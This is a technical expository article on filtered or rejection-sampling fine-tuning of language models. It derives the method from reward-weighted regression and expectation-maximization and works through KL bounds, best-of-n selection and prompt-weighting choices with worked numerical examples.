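# Reward-weighted regression and the failures of filtered fine-tuning

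## Filtered fine-tuning and where its theory came from

In filtered fine-tuning, developers try to improve a language model by sampling many of its outputs, keeping those that pass a test, and training the model to imitate them. The test is often mechanical, such as comparing the last line of a solution with an answer key, but it can also use a score from a second model that predicts what people would prefer. Many researchers call the procedure rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

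The theory behind filtered fine-tuning predates the practice and comes from reward-weighted regression (RWR), which roboticists adopted in the 2000s. RWR fits a new pattern of behaviour to samples of the old one, weighting each sample by the reward it earned. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, failures get zero weight and RWR becomes filtered fine-tuning. What researchers have proved about RWR's strengths and weaknesses therefore also applies to language models trained this way, at least where the proofs' assumptions hold.

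### The recipe

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) describes a clear version of filtered fine-tuning called ReST-EM. The researchers used it to train PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. One round has four steps.

1. **Sample.** The current model writes a fixed number of solutions to every problem, 32 for MATH and 64 for APPS. Sampling is random, at a temperature of 0.7 (lower temperatures favour the likeliest words), so one problem gets many different attempts.
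2. **Filter.** A program gives a solution reward 1 if its answer is correct or its code passes every unit test, and 0 otherwise. Solutions with reward 0 go. At most ten per problem stay, because easy problems would otherwise crowd out hard ones.
3. **Fit.** Training raises the log-probability of the surviving solutions, given their prompts. This is maximum likelihood, the same next-token objective that developers use on human-written text (a token is a word or piece of a word).
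4. **Repeat.** The newly trained model writes the next batch.

Several rounds of sampling and fine-tuning seem to help more than one round with a larger batch. When Singh and colleagues collected three times as many MATH solutions and trained once, their largest model scored 40.3%, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. The gaps are small, though, and on APPS, rounds after the first lowered test scores.

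### The named variants

Expert iteration is the oldest of the names in use, and it originally meant something slightly different. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a neural network to play the board game Hex. Their "expert" was a tree search that simulated thousands of continuations from a position, using the network to focus on promising moves. The network learned to imitate the search, which then became stronger because the improved network guided it better. The expert outperforms the network because it looks ahead, not because moves are filtered by a test. Language-model researchers mostly use the name for methods without the tree search. For example, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, use it for a method that draws 96 solutions per question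 and deletes wrong and duplicate ones.

*STaR*, the "Self-Taught Reasoner" (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), brought the loop to written reasoning. They had a six-billion-parameter model write a rationale and an answer to each question, and kept the rationales that ended in the right answer. They decoded greedily, taking the likeliest token at each step, so the model got only one attempt at each problem per round and would have learned nothing from a problem it failed. For those problems, they showed the model the correct answer, asked for a rationale leading to it, and trained on the result as if there had been no hint. When Singh and colleagues tried this, they got many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

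Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, introduced the name rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) for a single round of filtered fine-tuning. They trained a model on human solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, then sampled 100 solutions per question from it. They kept one correct solution for each distinct list of equations. Their results show why distinctness matters. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced 53.3 correct solutions per question, of which 5.25 were distinct, and training on the distinct ones raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter model produced 88.7 correct solutions per question but only 2.78 distinct ones, and its accuracy barely changed, from 54.6% to 54.5%.

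Some filters use graded scores instead of a pass–fail test. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) presents reward-ranked fine-tuning, which scores several responses to each prompt with a learned reward model and keeps the best one. Every prompt therefore contributes one example, even if all its responses were poor. Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), the direct ancestor of ReST-EM, instead keeps responses that score above a threshold, which it raises over several fitting passes through the same batch. Singh and colleagues could drop those extra passes in ReST-EM because their rewards were either 0 or 1, so every threshold in between selects the same solutions. By 2025 the names had largely merged, and *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) treats RAFT and rejection-sampling fine-tuning as one algorithm.

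| Method | Source of the samples | What survives | Where training starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration (Hex) | Tree search guided by the latest network | The search's choice of moves | A new network each round |
| STaR | Latest model, one greedy attempt, plus a hinted retry | Rationales with the right answer | Original pretrained model |
| RAFT | Latest model, several responses per prompt | The top-scoring response to each prompt | Latest model |
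| RFT | A model that has learned from human solutions | Correct solutions with distinct equations, plus the human data | Pretrained model, once only |
| ReST | Latest model | Outputs above a rising threshold, plus human data | Latest model |
| ReST-EM | Latest model | Up to ten correct solutions per problem | Original base model |
| Expert iteration (language models) | Latest model, 96 attempts | Correct solutions without duplicates | Original pretrained model |

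The model each round starts from, shown in the last column, affects results. Havrilla and colleagues found that going back to the pretrained model each round was crucial for the best performance. Singh and colleagues compared restarting from the base model with continuing from the previous round's model on programming problems. Scores on APPS were about equal, but scores on HumanEval, a benchmark outside the training data, were substantially better with restarting. In an idealized theory the starting point makes no difference, because a perfect maximum-likelihood fit depends only on the data. It can matter in practice because real training stops well short of a perfect fit.

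The recipe is still in use. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), by the OneRec Team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a language model that recommends short videos, products, advertisements and live streams. The team first trained a separate specialist for each of the four domains with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each output against others for the same prompt. The specialists then generated traces of reasoning and predictions for many users. The team kept the traces whose predicted item matched one the user had chosen, removed those with low-quality or inconsistent reasoning, and trained a single model on the rest by next-token prediction.

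This improved the breadth of the recommendations more than the top pick. In advertising, with reasoning switched on, the share of relevant items among the model's first 64 suggestions rose from 5.86% to 7.50%, but for the first suggestion alone it rose only from 1.32% to 1.34%. The samples come from other models, so the unified model learns from outputs it might rarely have produced itself.

### The problem it stands in for

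Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn from rewards. The agent's **policy** is a probability distribution over its possible actions in each state. For a language model the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token, but it is usually simpler to treat the whole output as one action. The policy is then π(y|x), the probability that the model answers prompt x with output y. A **reward** r(x, y) is a number that says how good the output is. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward,

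J(π) = E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from the training prompts and y from π(·|x).

When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the expected reward on a prompt is the probability that a sampled output passes, or the prompt's pass rate. J is the average pass rate over all prompts.

Policy-gradient algorithms optimize J directly. They sample from the current policy, adjust it slightly, and sample again from the adjusted policy. Singh and colleagues point out that this continual sampling takes a lot of compute when a model has tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Filtered fine-tuning takes less because it draws all of a round's samples in advance from a frozen copy of the model, the **sampling policy** π₀, and the rest is ordinary supervised training. But Qin and Springenberg (2025) explain in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that such training maximizes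 a lower bound on J rather than J itself.

To say how far training has moved a policy one needs a measure of distance between distributions. The usual one is the **KL divergence**,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

where the sum runs over all outputs and natural logarithms give a result in nats. It is zero only if p and q are the same. The average is over p, so the order matters. Dong and colleagues offer an optional penalty on KL(new model‖initial model), which makes it costly for the new model to produce responses that the initial model would almost never give. Maximum likelihood works with the opposite order. It minimizes KL(filtered samples‖new model), and there the cost falls on leaving out something that the filtered samples contain.

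**Entropy**, −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x), measures how spread out a single policy is. It is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and grows as the model divides its probability among more answers.

A related practical measure is **pass@k**, the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Models with the same average pass@1 can differ widely in pass@k. A model that always solves the same half of the problems, and only those, has a pass@1 of 0.5, as does a model that solves every problem half the time. With more attempts, the first stays at 0.5 while the second approaches 1. Real models fall between these extremes. After ordinary supervised training, Havrilla and colleagues' smaller Llama-2 model answered 41% of GSM8K questions correctly in one greedy attempt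 and 72% within 96 attempts.

### From expectation-maximization to language models

The mathematics begins with expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical procedure from 1977 for fitting a model when some of the data is hidden. EM alternates between estimating the hidden data with the current model (the E-step) and refitting the model to that estimate (the M-step). In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (1997), Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton applied EM to rewards. Suppose we observe that the agent succeeded but not which action it took. The E-step estimates which actions probably led to the success by weighting each action by its current probability times its reward. The M-step fits the policy to those weighted actions. Dayan and Hinton showed that expected reward never falls from one round to the next.

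Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal gave reward-weighted regression its name in 2007, in work on robot control. The definition in Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, is compact. Run the current policy πₙ, record the return R (the total reward) that follows each action a in state s, and choose

πₙ₊₁ = the policy π that maximizes E[R log π(a|s)], with the average taken over what πₙ did.

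The method suited robots because it handles continuous quantities such as joint torques as easily as discrete choices. Jens Kober and Peters followed with a related method called PoWER in 2008, and by 2019 other researchers had developed variants that learned high-dimensional control tasks.

Papers use the name RWR for two different methods. EM needs non-negative weights, and Peters and Schaal got them by taking the exponential of the reward. Singh and colleagues reserve the name RWR for that form. With rewards of 0 and 1, a plain exponential gives failures a weight of 1 and successes a weight of about 2.7, so nothing gets filtered out. Filtered fine-tuning matches the version that uses the rewards untransformed, which is what Štrupl and colleagues, and Qin and Springenberg, mean by RWR. Peters and Schaal had claimed that a suitable increasing transformation leaves the best policy unchanged,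 but Štrupl and colleagues showed that this is false. They also proved that RWR with untransformed positive rewards converges to the best possible policy, provided the policy can represent any distribution exactly. A neural network trained on a finite sample does not meet that condition.

Machine translation researchers built on RWR in the 2010s, but the later reasoning methods came partly from expert iteration, which Zelikman and colleagues cite as their inspiration. They noticed that with a 0/1 reward the policy gradient contains no term for failed samples, which makes their filter resemble reinforcement learning, but they left the connection for future work. Singh and colleagues made it explicit a year later. They treat sampling and filtering as the E-step and fine-tuning as the M-step, and they fit expert iteration, STaR, RFT and RAFT into the same scheme. This view has since become common.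 *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes removing failures as a form of reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning, with STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as instances.

### A model with three strategies

Suppose a model has a single prompt to answer, such as a counting problem, and can approach it in three ways.

| Strategy | Probability that π₀ picks it | Success rate |
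|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.02 | 1.0 |

Training can change how often the model picks each strategy but not how well a strategy works. This assumption is artificial, since real training also makes a model better at carrying out each strategy, but it isolates the part of learning that moves probability from one strategy to another. Strategy A might be a long calculation in which mistakes are easy to make, and half of the attempts that use it fail regardless of how the model came to choose it. The filter checks only whether the final answer is right and has no access to the strategy used. The policy with the highest expected reward uses C every time, but π₀ uses it in one attempt out of fifty.

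## The objective that filtered fine-tuning maximizes

Filtered fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a fixed set of past successful samples. The loss does not include J(π), the expected reward of the model being trained, but making those samples more likely does raise J(π) under certain conditions. Two standard derivations make these conditions explicit. They lead to the same loss on a single prompt, but weight prompts differently when there are many.

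### A bound from probability ratios

Take one prompt x, and write E₀ for an average over outputs sampled from the frozen policy π₀. The expected reward of a different policy π is an average over outputs of π, which nobody has sampled. Multiplying and dividing by π₀ turns it into an average over outputs that are already there:

J(π) = E₀[ (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) · r(x, y) ].

The ratio is the output's **importance weight**. It corrects for how much more or less often π produces that output than π₀ does. The identity holds as long as π₀ gives nonzero probability to every output π can produce.

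Importance weights are awkward to train with. For a long output the ratio is a product of hundreds of token-level ratios, so it can become enormous. Qin and Springenberg remove it with an old inequality, u ≥ 1 + log u, which holds for every positive u and is an equality only at u = 1. Putting the ratio in place of u and multiplying by the reward gives

J(π) ≥ E₀[ r(x, y) log π(y|x) ] + C,

where C = E₀[r(1 − log π₀)] does not depend on π. Training can therefore change only the term E₀[r log π], which is the objective of reward-weighted regression. With 0/1 rewards it equals the average log-probability of the kept samples, multiplied by the pass rate of π₀, which is a constant. Maximizing it is ordinary fine-tuning on the kept samples.

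Qin and Springenberg state the bound for strictly positive rewards, which excludes 0/1 rewards. The bound still holds when some rewards are zero, because multiplying both sides of an inequality by zero gives 0 ≥ 0. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, prove the same bound for any non-negative reward. They use it to train question-answering agents to ask clarifying questions, weighting each simulated conversation by its score.

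When π = π₀ every ratio is 1, so the bound touches the true objective at the sampling policy. That is where the guarantee of improvement comes from. Call the right-hand side B(π). If training finds a policy π₁ with B(π₁) > B(π₀), then

J(π₁) ≥ B(π₁) > B(π₀) = J(π₀).

An exact fit maximizes B, so it cannot do worse than π₀. This argument works only if the constant C is kept. Without C, the right-hand side is an average of log probabilities, which is never above zero and so gives no useful information about a success rate.

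The bound and the objective also have the same gradient at the sampling policy π₀. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at π₀ is the policy gradient divided by the pass rate, with the sign reversed because training minimizes a loss. The first step of fine-tuning is therefore a policy-gradient step with a different step size. Later steps are no longer policy-gradient steps, and the bound loosens as π moves away from π₀.

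The guarantee covers only expected reward on the training prompts, and it assumes that the likelihood of successes rises on average over all the outputs π₀ could have produced. A real dataset holds a few samples per prompt, and the bound doesn't rule out a network raising their likelihood by memorizing them. Singh and colleagues suspect that such overfitting made their programming test scores fall after the first round, since performance on the training problems kept rising.

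### The same loss from Jensen's inequality

Singh and colleagues derive their loss from expectation-maximization (EM) instead, and they start from the logarithm of the pass rate. Write p(x) for the pass rate of π on prompt x, and let q be any probability distribution over outputs. Then

log p(x) = log Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) = log E_q[ π(y|x) r(x, y) / q(y) ] ≥ E_q[ log( π(y|x) r(x, y) / q(y) ) ].

The last step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For 1 and 4, the logarithm of the average is 0.92 and the average of the logarithms is 0.69.

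The right-hand side depends on both q and π, and EM raises it by adjusting one at a time.

- **E-step.** Hold the model at π₀ and choose the q that makes the bound largest. The answer is q proportional to π₀(y|x) r(x, y). With a 0/1 reward this is the sampling policy's own distribution given that the output passed, or the **success-conditioned policy** π₊. Sampling from π₀ and throwing away the failures produces draws from it.
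- **M-step.** Hold q fixed and choose π. The terms containing only q are now constants, so the task is to maximize E_q[log π(y|x)], which is the same as minimizing KL(q‖π). This is the fine-tuning step.

After the E-step, the bound equals log p₀(x), where p₀(x) is the pass rate of π₀. If the M-step raises the bound, it also raises the pass rate, by the same sandwich argument as before.

The E-step also explains the name "rejection sampling", which in statistics means drawing from a convenient distribution and discarding some draws so that the rest follow a target distribution. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, treat the written reasoning as the hidden data and the final answer as the observed data. If the reasoning nearly determines the answer, the statistical acceptance rule reduces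 to keeping the correct outputs. They also note that STaR does not fit this scheme, because one greedy attempt is not a random draw from the model.

Let D be the average amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the kept outputs for a prompt. The ratio argument then gives a pass rate of at least p₀(1 + D), and Jensen's inequality gives at least p₀ · eᴰ. The Jensen bound is tighter, since eᴰ ≥ 1 + D. For a single prompt, p₀ is fixed and both bounds increase with D, so the same fit maximizes both.

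### The best fit in closed form

Since the M-step minimizes KL(π₊‖π), a model that can represent any distribution ends the round at π₊. Bayes' rule says what that is. For an action a with success rate s(a),

new probability of a = old probability of a × s(a) / average success rate.

The update raises the probability of actions that succeed more often than average and lowers the probability of the rest. Štrupl and colleagues proved the same formula for reward-weighted regression in general, with the expected return in place of the success rate. Brun and Sun (2026) point out in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that the two updates are identical.

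Suppose the model with three strategies makes 1,000 attempts. It uses strategy A in 600 of them, of which 300 pass, and B in 380, of which 228 pass. It uses C in the other 20, which all pass. The filter keeps the 548 passing samples, and the new policy uses the three strategies in the same proportions as those samples.

| Strategy | Old probability | Success rate | Success rate ÷ average | New probability |
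|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.547 |
| B | 0.380 | 0.6 | 1.09 | 0.416 |
| C | 0.020 | 1.0 | 1.82 | 0.036 |

The success rate rises from 0.548 to 0.560. A's share falls because its success rate is below average, though it still supplies more than half of the training data. C never fails and has by far the largest multiplier, but its starting share is very small, so it gains only 1.6 percentage points, while the mediocre B gains 3.6. Both lower bounds put the new success rate at 0.553 or more, which understates the actual improvement.

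The size of the gain follows from the formula. The new success rate is the average of s², taken over the old policy, divided by the average of s. Subtracting the old rate leaves

gain = (variance of s across the old policy's actions) / (average of s).

Here that is 0.0065 / 0.548, or 0.012. A variance cannot be negative, so an exact update never lowers the success rate, and it leaves the rate unchanged only if every action the policy uses succeeds equally often. Štrupl and colleagues proved this for positive rewards. Their argument extends to sequences of actions because improving the choice at one step raises expected return even if the old policy chooses the later actions, and improving those later choices too can only add to the gain. Brun and Sun proved the same for rewards from 0 to 1, including 0, provided the starting policy has some chance of reward from every state.

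Qin and Springenberg give an even smaller example, with two levers that succeed with probability 0.5 and 1. A policy that pulls them equally often succeeds 75% of the time. After filtering and fitting, it pulls the better lever two thirds of the time, and its success rate rises to about 83%. The best policy would always pull the better lever.

The effect of an exact round depends on what counts as an action. Russo treats each token as one. The round then multiplies a token's probability by the chance of eventual success after that token, divided by the chance just before it, so a token that raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.6 becomes twice as likely. Text generation has no outside randomness, because the next state is just the old text plus the new token. Applying the update exactly at every token would therefore reproduce the distribution of passing outputs. If the checker always returns the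 same result for the same text, the new model would never fail on a training prompt.

No real model does this. Singh and colleagues reported gains of about six points on math test problems. A network trained on a few samples presumably learns which approach works better much more easily than it learns exactly where each calculation would go wrong. The three-strategy model is the extreme case, in which the network learns only which approach works better.

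Russo also bounds how far an imperfect fit can be from the exact one. If the loss on successful outputs is Δ nats above its minimum, then for text generation the success rate is within √(Δ/2) of the exact policy's. An excess loss of 0.02 nats per output therefore allows a difference of up to ten percentage points. Because the loss is summed over all the tokens in an output, which may number in the thousands, even 0.02 nats is hard to achieve.

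### Changing the rewards

The closed form requires nonnegative rewards. It sets each action's probability to its share of the total reward, and that share can be negative if some rewards are. The derivation also fails with negative rewards, because multiplying u ≥ 1 + log u by a negative number reverses the inequality. The objective may also have no maximum. If an output has reward −1, its term in the objective is −log π(y|x), which grows without limit as the output's probability approaches zero.

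Mukherjee and colleagues use negative weights anyway when they train on standardized rewards, which they get by subtracting a mean from each reward and dividing by a standard deviation. They prove that the training objective is then no longer a proper lower bound on expected reward. It stays within a certain distance of it, but that distance depends on the largest possible probability ratio. They accept this because standardizing makes the gradient estimates less noisy, and they report better policies in their experiments. They also stop after one pass through the data, which should help keep the ratios moderate.

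Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves the best fit as it was, since the constant cancels. Adding one does not. With a constant c added to every reward, the update becomes

new probability = old probability × (s + c) / (average success rate + c),

and the gain shrinks to the variance divided by (average success rate + c). The three-strategy model shows the effect for several codings of failure and success.

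| Reward for failure, success | A | B | C | Success rate after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.547 | 0.416 | 0.036 | 0.560 |
| 1, 2.72 (exponential of 0 and 1) | 0.575 | 0.397 | 0.028 | 0.554 |
| 1, 2 | 0.581 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.552 |
| 9, 10 | 0.597 | 0.382 | 0.021 | 0.549 |

With rewards of 1 for failure and 2 for success, every sample enters the training set once and every success enters it a second time. About 65% of the total weight then goes to imitating π₀, including its failures. Adding a constant c to every reward adds a penalty of c · KL(π₀‖π) to the objective, which keeps the new policy close to the old one. The added constant also slows progress over repeated rounds, as Dayan and Hinton had already observed. Each round multiplies the odds of choosing C over B by the ratio of their rewards, which is 1.67 with the original rewards and 1.25 after adding 1.

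Adding a constant to every reward does not change the policy gradient in expectation, because a policy's probabilities always sum to 1 and so the average of ∇ log π over its own samples is zero. This is why policy-gradient algorithms can subtract a baseline, which changes only the noise. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of rewards between 9 and 10, which make each sample's gradient about ten times as large as rewards between 0 and 1 would. At π₀, the slope of the fine-tuning loss matches the policy gradient, so adding a constant doesn't change the first step in expectation. Away from π₀ it does change the loss's expected gradient, and therefore the policy that training ends with.

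Non-linear transformations of the reward can make reward-weighted regression converge on a worse action, which is a more serious problem than slow convergence. Štrupl and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.67, so the first is better. Replacing each reward r with 3ʳ, which is positive and strictly increasing, changes the first action's reward to 3. The second action then gives 9 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 3.67, so reward-weighted regression on the transformed rewards would converge on the second action. The transformation stretches high rewards more than low ones, which favours actions with variable results.

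This problem arises with graded scores, such as those of a learned reward model, but not with a pass–fail reward. Any increasing transformation of two values is a rescaling plus a shift, so taking the exponential of 0 and 1 has the same effect as adding 0.58 to the original rewards. This makes each round less effective but doesn't change which policy is best.

Graded scores between 0 and 1 do not need a transformation. Russo suggests treating each score as the probability of success, so an output with score 0.7 gets the label "success" with probability 0.7, and training uses the outputs with that label. The expected success rate under these random labels equals the expected score, so everything proved for 0/1 rewards also holds for graded scores. Qin and Springenberg do something similar with ranked quality classes, adding an output to the training set once for every threshold it clears.

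### Pooling samples or weighting prompts equally

With many prompts, developers have to decide how much each one counts. The simplest choice is to pool all the kept samples and train on them uniformly, which weights each prompt in proportion to its pass rate. If two prompts have pass rates of 0.9 and 0.05 and are sampled equally often, the easier one supplies 0.9/0.95, or about 95%, of the kept samples.

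Pooling the kept samples weights each prompt by its pass rate. This favors easy prompts, and it is the right weighting for average success. Fitting a prompt's kept samples changes its pass rate proportionally, and the same proportional change adds more to average success on an easy prompt. Raising a pass rate of 0.9 by a tenth adds 0.09, while raising one of 0.05 by a tenth adds 0.005. Averaging the ratio argument over prompts gives the pooled loss, which bounds average success from below.

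The alternative is to average the kept samples within each prompt first and then over prompts, so that both prompts count equally. This gives the Jensen bound averaged over prompts, which bounds the average *logarithm* of the pass rate. A model can improve on one objective while getting worse on the other. Suppose training raises the hard prompt from 0.05 to 0.10 and lowers the easy one from 0.90 to 0.84. Average success falls from 0.475 to 0.470, but average log success rises from −1.55 to −1.24.

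Average success and log success differ in how they weight each prompt's gradient. *RL2ML* (2026) gives the weights as 1 for average success and 1/p for log success, where p is the pass rate. A prompt with p = 0.05 gets 20 times as much weight under log success as under average success, while a prompt with p = 0.9 gets only 1.1 times as much. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the gradient of log success is also the sum of the gradients of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, each divided by its k. Training on log success therefore also gives weight to rare solutions that would turn up only after many attempts.

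Finite sampling weakens this emphasis on hard prompts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, analyse the version in which the model gives M answers to a prompt, training averages over the correct ones, and prompts with no correct answer drop out. Their formula implies an effective weight of (1 − (1 − p)ᴹ)/p rather than 1/p. For p = 0.05 and 32 samples, this is about 16 instead of 20, and it never exceeds M, however hard the prompt is. Getting the logarithm exactly requires sampling each prompt until the model has given a set number of correct answers, which could take very long on the hardest prompts.

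Published recipes differ on this point, and some depart from their own derivations. Singh and colleagues start from log success, and their E-step divides by each prompt's pass rate to make q a proper distribution. Their training objective omits that division, so it pools correct samples across prompts. Their cap of ten solutions per problem partly offsets the extra weight this gives to easy problems. With 32 samples each, a problem with pass rate 0.9 would yield about 29 correct solutions but contributes only ten, while a problem with pass rate 0.05 contributes 1.6 on average. The cap therefore reduces the easy problem's share of the two problems' solutions from 95% to 86%. Yao and colleagues average within each prompt, as the EM derivation requires, and criticize equal sampling budgets for tilting the accepted samples towards easy prompts. RAFT keeps a single response per prompt, so it weights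 prompts equally.

The choice would not matter for a model flexible enough to fit every prompt separately, because each prompt would get its own success-conditioned policy whatever its weight. Similarly, Davis and Recht point out that any increasing function of the pass rate is maximized when every answer is correct. The weights matter when prompts share parameters and fitting one better means fitting another worse, or when training stops early. Both are normal for language models. Štrupl and colleagues note the equivalent effect in RWR, where, if the policy cannot fit everything, errors count more in states that it visits often and that have high value.

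Researchers disagree about whether the logarithm is a better goal. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue for it by analogy with supervised learning, where maximizing the log-probability of the right answer is standard. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer it to plain average success. They object that the logarithm is a true maximum-likelihood objective only if each question has a single correct answer.

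The objection is weaker for mathematics problems with one numerical answer. The pass rate on such a problem is the model's probability of the observed answer, summed over all the chains of reasoning that lead to it. The pass rate on a programming task with thousands of valid solutions cannot be interpreted this way, so the choice there depends on whether raising the pass rate on a hard task from 5% to 10% is worth losing six percentage points on an easy one.

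## The built-in limit on how far one round moves the model

An exact round of filtered fine-tuning can move the model only so far, because a filter removes outputs and never adds any. This limit holds even though the loss has no term that keeps the new model close to the sampling policy. If a fraction p of the outputs for a prompt pass, discarding the rest makes each passing output 1/p times as likely as before, which is the largest increase possible. A model that passes half the time can at most double the probability of any answer, phrase or strategy.

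Filtered fine-tuning is implicitly KL-regularized in this sense. But the limit works differently from an ordinary KL penalty, and it doesn't always hold for the trained network.

### The closest policy that always passes

Suppose a policy q always passes on some prompt. It can use only passing outputs, and for each of those π₀(y) = p · π₊(y), where π₊ is the success-conditioned policy. Substituting this into the KL divergence gives

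KL(q‖π₀) = KL(q‖π₊) + log(1/p).

The last term is the same for every q that always passes, and KL(q‖π₊) is zero only when q is π₊. The success-conditioned policy π₊ is therefore the closest to π₀ of all policies that always pass, with KL(π₊‖π₀) equal to log(1/p) nats. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove this for any finite set of outputs in *RL's Razor*. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that this makes π₊ the ideal target, since it drops every wrong answer and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions.

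The distance to π₊ is 0.11 nats for a pass rate of 0.9, 0.60 for the three-strategy model's 0.548, and 3.00 for a pass rate of 0.05. An ordinary KL penalty makes a model give up some reward to stay close, but filtering uses closeness only to choose among policies that already pass every time, so π₊ remains the target however far away it is.

The distance log(1/p) also applies only to the target π₊, and a trained network can end up much further from π₀. Suppose the training set contains a single 500-token solution to a prompt, and π₀ gave its tokens an average log-probability of −0.3. A network that memorizes this solution has moved 150 nats from π₀ on that prompt. If the pass rate was 0.5, π₊ was only 0.69 nats from π₀.

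Experiments support the theory when the samples are plentiful or fresh. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to label handwritten digits as even or odd, counting any digit of the right parity as correct. They could compute the closest always-correct distribution exactly, and supervised training on labels drawn from it preserved more of the network's earlier skill than reinforcement learning did. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on science questions, sampling from the current model throughout and learning only from correct answers. For the same accuracy, this moved the model much less in KL than fine-tuning on correct answers from GPT-4o. GRPO, which also learns from failures, gave similar results, so where the samples came from seems to have mattered more than whether the model learned from failures.

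But filtered fine-tuning doesn't refresh its samples during a round. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that training only on data from the initial policy did not prevent a model from forgetting earlier skills, while generating new data every epoch reduced the forgetting substantially. So a target close to π₀ doesn't guarantee that the trained model stays close to π₀.

### Top fractions and best-of-n

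With graded scores, developers often keep the highest-scoring part of a batch. Keeping the top 10% is a filter with a pass rate of 0.1, so the exact fit lies log 10 = 2.30 nats from π₀. (Whether a high score reflects a good output or a lucky one is a separate problem.)

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, as RAFT does. To find its distance from π₀, rank all possible outputs by score and let u be the fraction of π₀'s outputs that score lower than a given one. For a random output, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 outputs must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives

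KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.40 nats for n = 10. This is less than the 2.30 nats for the top 10% because the selection is less strict. In 35% of cases, none of the ten samples falls in the top tenth.

Many papers used this formula as an exact value until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the distance from π₀ cannot exceed log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit. At n = 10 the true distance is 0.685 nats, about half of what the formula gives.

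Beirami and colleagues prove the bound for a finite set of outputs with no tied scores. They also show that the formula overstates the distance by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. For n = 10 the error is at most 180δ, which is negligible if no output has probability above one in 100,000. This condition is plausible for long written solutions but not for one-word answers.

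*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to infinitely many outputs and to tied scores, as long as outputs with the same score keep their relative frequencies. The formula is exact if scores vary continuously and each output has its own score. Pass–fail rewards are far from meeting these conditions because all passing outputs tie.

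Mroueh also shows that if the scores under π₀ have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the average score by more than σ√(2·KL), where KL is the policy's divergence from π₀. For normally distributed scores, best-of-10 has a KL of 1.40 nats and gains 1.54σ, against a bound of 1.67σ. Keeping the top 10% has a KL of 2.30 nats and gains 1.76σ, against a bound of 2.15σ. This raises the average score slightly more than best-of-10 but moves the model much further.

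### Exponential weights and an explicit penalty

Developers who want to control the distance can put a KL penalty into the objective. The policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀), with y drawn from π(·|x),

is π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. A larger β keeps π* closer to π₀. Fitting π* takes the same weighted regression as before, but each sample has weight exp(r/β) instead of r. For normally distributed scores this policy reaches Mroueh's bound exactly.

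With 0/1 rewards, every failure has weight 1 and every success has weight exp(1/β). For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.548, an exact fit over whole outputs gives these results.

| β | Weight of a success relative to a failure | New pass rate | KL from π₀ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.767 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.900 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.985 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.99996 | 0.60 |
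| Filtering | Failures have weight 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

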